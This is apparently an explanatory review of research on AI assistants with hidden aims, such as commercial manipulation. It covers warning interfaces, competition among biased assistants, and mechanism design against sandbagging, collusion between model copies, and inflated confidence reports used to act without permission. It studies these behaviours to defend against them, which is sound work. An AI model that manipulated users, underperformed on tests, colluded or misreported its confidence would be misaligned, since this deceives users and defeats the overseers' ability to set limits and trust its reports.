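People notice manipulation much more when they can compare a manipulative answer with a neutral one. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people such pairs for eleven kinds of manipulation and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. In one pair, a user asked which colour of light would help her sleep, and one answer added a list of lamps with prices. Thirty-one people identified this as manipulative, but only 19 identified a needlessly long answer and only 17 identified excessive flattery.

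Bayes' rule can explain much of this pattern. If every manipulative assistant flatters, but so do four in five honest ones, flattery raises the odds of a hidden aim by only a quarter. If every manipulative assistant volunteers a list of products, but only one in twenty honest ones does, a list raises the odds twentyfold. Consistent with this, participants told Shi and colleagues that praise and agreement seemed like normal politeness from a chatbot. One found it "heart-warming" when the chatbot praised a user for stopping her medication.

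These rates would probably be lower in everyday use, where people see one answer and no interviewer asks about it. The participants were also all under 30 and used chatbots regularly. Noticing a tactic did not always lead them to reject it, and some liked the manipulative answer because it was comforting or convenient.

### An interface that names the tactic

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a much more detailed warning than a label. They had 488 people ask for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky investments. After the assistant's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. These participants could open a tagged reply to see the relevant words, how the tactic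 might be affecting them and which hidden aim it served.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's aim on a 100-point scale without the interface, and 3.3 points with it. If a user knows that an assistant will argue for the same conclusion whatever the facts are, her belief shouldn't move at all on average. The margin of error for the 3.3 points is about 0.4 to 6.2, so the interface brought the average movement close to zero but probably not all the way.

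Participants with the interface also trusted the assistant's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Their opinion of its ethics fell further than their opinion of its ability, which makes sense because the interface gave them information about the assistant's aims, not its skill.

This probably worked better than the labels on books partly because participants already had an opinion on the subject and could return to it if they distrusted the assistant's arguments. Someone choosing among five unfamiliar books has no earlier opinion to return to. The interface also explained what the assistant was trying to do and how, while the label only marked a book as sponsored. No experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time. Some participants may also have reported less change because they had just learned from the interface that the assistant was manipulating them.

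There are two theoretical reasons to expect such warnings to help less outside the laboratory. One is that a warning about an honest assistant does harm. In the Bronze and Gold example, a user who wrongly distrusts an aligned assistant goes back to buying Bronze every time, and her payoff falls from 1 to 0.6. Everyone in this experiment had a manipulative assistant, so it couldn't measure how often the interface would make people reject good advice. The simulated users who knew that their chatbot might flatter them, but not how often, had a similar problem because they had to work out how much to discount what it told them.

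The other reason is that an operator can respond to the warning. The book-selling chatbots changed their tactics when told to hide their intent, and an operator that knew which tactics triggered a tag could avoid them. In Onuchic's model of sellers with hidden motives, revealing the motive can also lead a seller to disclose less. Smith and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which disclosing a bias backfired because people gave the biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

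The interface also had information that it wouldn't normally get. Before each reply, the assistant wrote down which tactic and aim it would use, and the tags came from these plans. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was at most 0.11. A working version would therefore need either a much better detector or the cooperation of the company behind the assistant.

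### Hidden aims in deployed assistants

The researchers gave the assistants their hidden aims in all of these experiments. The results show that an assistant with such an aim can steer many users, but they don't show how many deployed assistants have one. Outsiders can't easily find out, because they would need to see the system prompts, training objectives and logs.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested popular models that had no instructions to favour anyone. It asked them about controversies involving the companies that built them and scored how favourably they answered. Some companies' models played down their own maker's controversies more than other models did. The study does not establish whether the companies intended this or it emerged in training. It also covers only one subject, and a slanted answer on that subject does most users little harm.

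Advertising is now common in the major chatbots, but most of it is not hidden. ChatGPT has had adverts since February 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how Google places adverts above, below and sometimes inside its AI Overviews, while Microsoft keeps them separate from Copilot's answers. These adverts are more like listing a sponsored book first, which had little effect, than like having a chatbot argue for the book.

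Two developments could bring adverts closer to persuasion. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model works out what a user wants from several turns of conversation, to help choose which adverts she sees. What she says to get better advice therefore also helps advertisers reach her. OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September 2026. A user who clicks on an advert can talk to an agent that the business sponsors. She will know who is paying for it, but more than half of the readers who saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book.

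## Competition among assistants and rewards for honest reports

A user who suspects that an assistant is selling her something can ask another one, and the two may correct each other if they earn their money differently. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) worked out when several assistants can together serve a user as well as one that shares her goals, even if none of them does, in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*.

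Their main example is a doctor who consults assistants sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and only one is right for the patient. The doctor scores 1 if she prescribes the right drug and 0 if not. Each assistant gets the doctor's score, plus 2 if she prescribes its sponsor's drug and minus 2 if she prescribes the rival's.

| Right drug and prescription | Doctor | A's assistant | B's assistant |
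|---|---|---|---|
| A is right, she prescribes A | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| A is right, she prescribes B | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| B is right, she prescribes A | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| B is right, she prescribes B | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Both assistants' payoffs give more weight to sales than to patients, so in every case each assistant's payoff is higher when the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. Because a sale for one company is a sale lost by the other, the two biases cancel, and the average of the assistants' payoffs equals the doctor's payoff in every row.

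Collina and colleagues require only that some weighted average of the assistants' payoffs comes close to the user's payoff u. For every action a and state y:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The weights w are zero or more and sum to 1, c is any constant, and ε is the largest remaining gap. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the assistants' payoffs. In the drug example, the weights are one half each and ε is 0.

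### Why one of the sellers reveals the truth

The game extends Bayesian persuasion to several senders and longer conversations. Each provider fixes a conversation rule, which determines how its assistant replies at every point in a conversation. The providers choose their rules at the same time. The user sees all the rules, decides how to question the assistants, talks to each one separately and then acts.

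Suppose drug A is right with probability 0.6. If neither assistant reveals anything, the doctor always prescribes A, and B's assistant gets −1.4 on average. It would get 0.6 by committing to name the right drug every time, so silence is not an equilibrium. If B's assistant instead used the rule that would be best for it as the only persuader, the doctor would prescribe B 80 per cent of the time. A's assistant would then get −0.6, and could raise this to 1.4 by committing to name the right drug every time.

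The general proof works the same way. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user does worse than she would with an aligned assistant. If any one provider switches to the rule an aligned assistant would use, she learns her best action and takes it, so her gain is the same whichever provider switches. Because the weighted average of the providers' payoffs matches hers, the weighted average of what each would gain by switching equals her gain. That gain is positive, so at least one provider would also gain by switching, and the original rules were not an equilibrium. If the payoffs match only to within ε, the average can be off by ε both before and after the switch, so she may do up to 2ε worse in equilibrium than with an aligned assistant.

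This works only if the providers respond to each other. In an example by Collina and colleagues, a judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor scores 2 for convicting the guilty, 1 for convicting the innocent and 0 for an acquittal. A defence lawyer scores 2 for acquitting the innocent, 1 for acquitting the guilty and 0 for a conviction. The lawyers' scores always add up to the judge's.

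If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer describes every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent, since half is the largest share at which the judge will still acquit. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without hearing either lawyer. But if the prosecutor takes the defence lawyer's rule into account, revealing the truth raises the prosecutor's payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 and gives the judge 2. Consulting several biased sources is therefore not enough if each was designed as if the user would consult no other.

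### Three versions of the guarantee

This theorem assumes that an aligned assistant could teach the user her best action given everything that she and the assistants know. This holds if, for example, the assistant's messages can convey all its information. Under this assumption, the user's utility in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what she would get with an aligned assistant.

A second theorem covers a user who makes mistakes. In each round she honestly reports how good she currently thinks each action is, and at the end she chooses by the Boltzmann rule, so she usually picks the action that looks best. The theorem assumes that her information and the assistants' are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other, as with two noisy measurements of the same thing. Her payoff is then close to the best possible, with a gap of 2ε plus some terms for her errors.

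Those terms shrink very slowly. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the formula guarantees that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, with 99 per cent probability, only after about 600 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations may reach that accuracy much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

In the third version, the user evaluates all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves her best, as a hospital might after a trial period. Collina and colleagues need no assumption about her information in this version. If the chosen assistant served her more than 2ε worse than an aligned one would, some provider would gain by offering the aligned assistant's rule and winning her over. Providers in this model earn nothing from being chosen, but they care about what she does, whichever assistant advises her.

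This version is closest to how organisations buy software, but the trial has to measure how well the user's decisions turn out. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update measured ratings and use, and a hospital that chose its assistant by those measures could reward flattery.

### Do the biases of language models cancel?

Collina and colleagues tested the convex hull condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini played an ordinary person and rated 1,000 actions from wrong to right. The same model then rated them again under each of 100 rewordings of its instructions, which represented 100 imperfect attempts to capture that person's values. The best weighted combination of these 100 sets of ratings had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single set.

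The target in this test was the model's own answer to the original instructions, so the answers to the reworded instructions unsurprisingly scattered around it. MovieLens is a harder test because the target was the average rating that real people gave each film. There the best combination reduced the error by about 75 per cent, or 71 per cent if the weights had to sum to 1. A simple average did worse than the best single set of ratings. The results were similar when the rewordings were replaced with variations on six distinct outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or those of fans of six film genres.

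The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains Americans' answers to survey questions on subjects such as gender, race and climate. Collina and colleagues compared the answers of 50 people on each of four surveys with those of nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models matched individual people's answers better than any single model did, and the match generally improved as more models were added.

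These tests support the idea that a mixture of models can come closer to a person's values than any single model can. They are weaker evidence for the condition in the theorem, because the average error can be small even when the gap is large for some action in some state. The tests also involved no products for sale, so they can't show whether the commercial interests of real providers cancel out.

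A further simulation tested the equilibria themselves with up to six assistants, using small payoff tables, one of which was based on film ratings. The user always got at least the guaranteed payoff, sometimes exactly that but more often a higher one. Adding a second assistant brought a large improvement in most cases.

### Biases that every provider shares

Competition can't remove a bias that all the providers share. Suppose some patients need exercise and no drug, and both companies' assistants gain an extra 0.3 when the doctor prescribes either drug. With equal weights, the average payoff is 0.3 too high for drugs and correct for exercise. The best choice of the constant c leaves an error of 0.15 for both, so ε is 0.15 and the guarantee falls by 0.3. Adding more drug companies would not help, but adding an assistant sponsored by a health insurer might, because an insurer loses money on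 prescriptions.

Many chatbot providers earn more when people use their products more, so competition may well leave a bias towards longer conversations in place. Training on users' approval may create another such bias. Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could also hold if every developer tries to match the user's payoff but makes random errors, since these average out. With equal weights, ten actions and ten states, their formula requires about 1,660 models to bring ε down to 0.05 with 95 per cent probability. The errors also have to be independent, which is doubtful when developers use similar data and training methods.

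The user must also know the providers' rules. B's assistant gains by becoming honest only if the doctor notices and starts to follow its advice. If she can't tell the honest rule from a sales pitch, B won't sell more by being honest. Under cheap talk, each assistant would always argue for its own drug, and the doctor would do no better than without them. Collina and colleagues expect cheap talk to become more relevant as assistants start to adapt over time. They also note that the equilibria are hard to compute and that the user in their model interprets everything she hears correctly.

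### Older results on several senders

Economists studied advice from several senders long before they applied the idea to chatbots. Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two biased advisers can reveal everything they know through cheap talk, without any commitment, if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a user is deciding how much to put into stocks and how much life insurance to buy. One assistant earns fees on stock funds and the other on insurance, but each otherwise wants what is best for her. She can ask the first only about insurance and the second only about stocks. Each answer then affects only a choice on which the assistant agrees with her, so neither has a reason to lie.

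This requires the assistants to be biased in different directions. If both earned fees on stock funds, she could trust their advice on insurance but not on stocks. She also has to know what each assistant earns money from, but not how much it earns.

Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica extended Bayesian persuasion to several senders in 2016. They found that if senders can disclose everything, there is always an equilibrium in which they do. When two assistants both reveal the full truth, neither can change what the user knows by withholding it, even if both earn commission on Gold plans. But those two assistants also have an equilibrium in which one stays silent and the other uses the rule that would be best for a single persuader. In that equilibrium, the user is no better off than without advice.

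The convex hull condition rules out such bad equilibria. Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui had already shown in 2020 that senders with directly opposed interests reveal everything in every equilibrium, but only if the receiver has a different best action in each state. Collina and colleagues don't need that assumption, and their providers can agree with each other on a great deal as long as their disagreements with the user cancel out.

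### Tests that an assistant can fail on purpose

A developer can also change an assistant's incentives directly, by choosing what to reward and what to permit. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study a designer who doesn't know what an assistant wants or can do. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead people with private information to behave as the designer wants.

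An assistant can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its ability. It can therefore withhold evidence of its ability but not forge it, like the sellers in a disclosure game.

Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle for this setting. A designer can replace any complicated system of tests, messages and rewards with a simpler one that achieves the same result. She asks the assistant for its type and recommends what to do, with rewards that make it best for the assistant to answer honestly and follow the recommendation. This works because she can do on the assistant's behalf whatever its type would have done in the complicated system. An assistant that can pass for a weaker type could already have sent that type's messages, so the simpler system gives it no new way to cheat. But the rewards must also deter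 an assistant from combining deviations, such as feigning weakness to get permission and then using its full ability.

Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how ability and bias are related. Suppose an assistant makes purchases for a user. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the assistant would like to spend b more than that. Its ability is the largest purchase it can carry out. The user can't check the right amount, but she can set a spending limit.

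If she knew b, her best limit would be 1 − b, or the assistant's ability if that is lower. This is because a limit should equal the average right amount in the cases where it binds. For example, when b = 0.4, a limit of 0.6 binds whenever the right amount is above 0.2, and the amounts from 0.2 to 1 average 0.6.

Now compare two ways in which ability and bias could be related:

| | Weak assistant | Strong assistant |
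|---|---|---|
| Strong is less biased | Ability 0.5, bias 0.3, best limit 0.5 | Ability 1, bias 0.1, best limit 0.9 |
| Strong is more biased | Ability 0.8, bias 0.1, best limit 0.8 | Ability 1, bias 0.4, best limit 0.6 |

In the upper row, the strong assistant gets more freedom by showing its ability, and the weak one can't imitate it, so the user can set the limits as if she knew which assistant she had. In the lower row, the strong assistant would pretend to be weak to get the limit of 0.8. The user therefore can't give the weak assistant a higher limit, and she does best to give both the same one. If they are equally likely, that limit is about 0.71, and the test doesn't help her set it.

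Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. If bias rises and then falls with ability, the best policy treats assistants in a middle range of ability alike and gives more freedom to those that prove they are above it. The results give companies a reason to be careful with safety policies that restrict a model more when it scores higher on tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that could pursue its goals better with more freedom would have an incentive to score badly.

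### Scoring assistants against each other

If no test can reveal what an assistant knows, another assistant's report may help. Suppose two assistants look into whether a health plan covers a user's surgeon, as half of such plans do. If the plan covers the surgeon, both assistants find evidence of coverage. If it doesn't, one of them, chosen at random, finds evidence of coverage and the other finds evidence against it. The user wants to buy the plan only if both have found evidence of coverage.

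An assistant with evidence "for" thinks the other has the same with probability 2/3, while one with evidence "against" is sure that the other has evidence "for". Peer scoring uses this difference. Each report implies a pair of probabilities for the other assistant's report, and the score is:

score = 2 × (probability given to the other's actual report) − (sum of the squares of both probabilities)

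| Report | The other reports "for" | The other reports "against" |
|---|---|---|
| "For" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Against" | 1 | −1 |

If the other assistant is honest, an assistant with evidence "for" expects a score of 5/9 from saying so and 1/3 from lying. An assistant with evidence "against" expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. Either lie lowers the expected score by 2/9, even though nobody checks the plan.

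Suppose each assistant also earns $100 if the user buys. An assistant with evidence "against" knows that a lie would lead to a sale, so it will report honestly only if 2/9 of a point is worth more than $100. Each point must then be worth more than $450, and at that rate honest assistants would earn an average of about $300 each per question. The user could recover this by charging each assistant a fixed fee of $300, but an honest assistant would then sometimes lose $250.

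Bergemann and colleagues show that rewards this large can make assistants do anything they are able to do, as long as assistants of different types have different beliefs about each other. The reward has to grow as those beliefs become more alike. If they differ by only one percentage point, each point of the score must be worth 5,000 times what the assistant could gain by lying. They assume that rewards are free and unlimited, which may be reasonable for a model in training, where a reward is only a number, but not for a company that earns commission in dollars.

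The designer also has to know what each type believes about the others. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which Qiu and others avoided this requirement by having a separate language model estimate how likely one model's answer is, given another's. Training on the resulting scores recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive.

Even with the right scores, honesty is only one possible equilibrium. In the example, one assistant could always say "for" and the other always "against", whatever they found. Neither would gain by changing its report alone, and the user would learn nothing and never buy. Two copies of the same model might agree to always say "for", which would be worse for her. They would make a sale every time, and each would average 7/9 instead of the 2/3 it gets from honesty. Each could then raise its score by switching to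 "against", so this works only if they can keep to the agreement. Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to later work.

A designer can also penalize assistants for disagreeing. Suppose two assistants each manage half of a user's savings. One wants to hold b more in stocks than is right for her, and the other wants to hold b less. If she subtracts 4.5 times the square of the difference between their holdings from each one's reward, they end up only 0.1b above and below the right share. With b = 0.12, each one's error is 1.2 percentage points instead of 12, and she doesn't need to know b. A larger penalty reduces the error further. But she needs to know how their biases are related. If both want to hold b more, they already agree, and the penalty has no effect.

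### When a confidence report also decides who acts

When the truth eventually comes out, a designer can score a report against what happened. Suppose an assistant says how confident it is that a task will succeed. The Brier score is −(r − outcome)², where r is the reported probability and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true probability is p, the expected score is:

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

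This is highest when r = p, so an assistant that cares only about its score reports honestly. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong when the same report also determines whether the assistant may act without asking.

Suppose the user lets it act alone if it reports at least 0.8, and acting alone is worth 0.1 to it. For a task with a true probability of 0.6, reporting 0.8 lowers its expected score by 0.2² = 0.04 and gains it 0.1, so it exaggerates. It does the same whenever:

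value of acting alone > (threshold − p)²

In this case, this covers every task whose true chance of success is between about 48 and 80 per cent. The user thinks every task she approves has at least an 80 per cent chance of success, but some are more likely to fail than succeed.

She could raise the threshold to allow for this. If acting alone were worth only 0.01 to the assistant, it would exaggerate by up to 0.1, so a threshold of 0.9 would pass exactly the tasks with a probability of 0.8 or more. Her decisions would be right even though many of the reports were false. But if acting alone were worth 0.1, even a threshold of 1 would let through tasks with a probability of 0.69. Lovén and colleagues prove that when the value of acting alone is small enough, a sharp threshold is optimal for the user, so a gentler rule that restored honest reports would make her decisions worse.

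The main theorem applies when the most helpful action sometimes falls below the confidence threshold for acting alone. An assistant then can't always choose the most helpful action, report its confidence honestly and act without asking permission, though it can do any two of these. An honest assistant that always picks the most helpful action has to ask permission for some tasks. To avoid asking, it must either exaggerate its confidence or choose safer but less useful actions.

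Ordinary checks of calibration may miss misreporting. Suppose half of an assistant's tasks succeed 95 per cent of the time and the other half 75 per cent of the time. If it reports 0.85 for every task, its reports match its overall success rate, so a user who compared the two would find nothing wrong. But the reports don't show which tasks are risky, and even the riskier half pass a threshold of 0.8. Lovén and colleagues therefore require honesty about each task. Exaggeration that does show up in the averages still takes many tasks to detect. By their formula, about 600 are enough to detect an average exaggeration of 0.1 with error rates of 5 per cent.

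They also ran an experiment with language models, generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. The experiment confirmed all five hypotheses across 540 configurations, and they got the same results with two more model families.

One solution is to require the assistant to report its confidence honestly and pass the tasks it is unsure about to a trusted person or a better model. This assumes that somebody can enforce honesty, which is the original problem. The other is to have a separate critic report how likely the assistant is to be right, and to reward the critic only for accuracy. The critic gains nothing when the assistant acts alone, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

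The critic has to know as much about each task as the assistant does, and small errors in its estimates affect which tasks are approved more than they affect the critic's score. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the critic's estimates are too high by 0.05 half the time and too low by 0.05 the other half. Its average score falls by 0.0025, but 2.5 per cent of all tasks pass the threshold when they should not.
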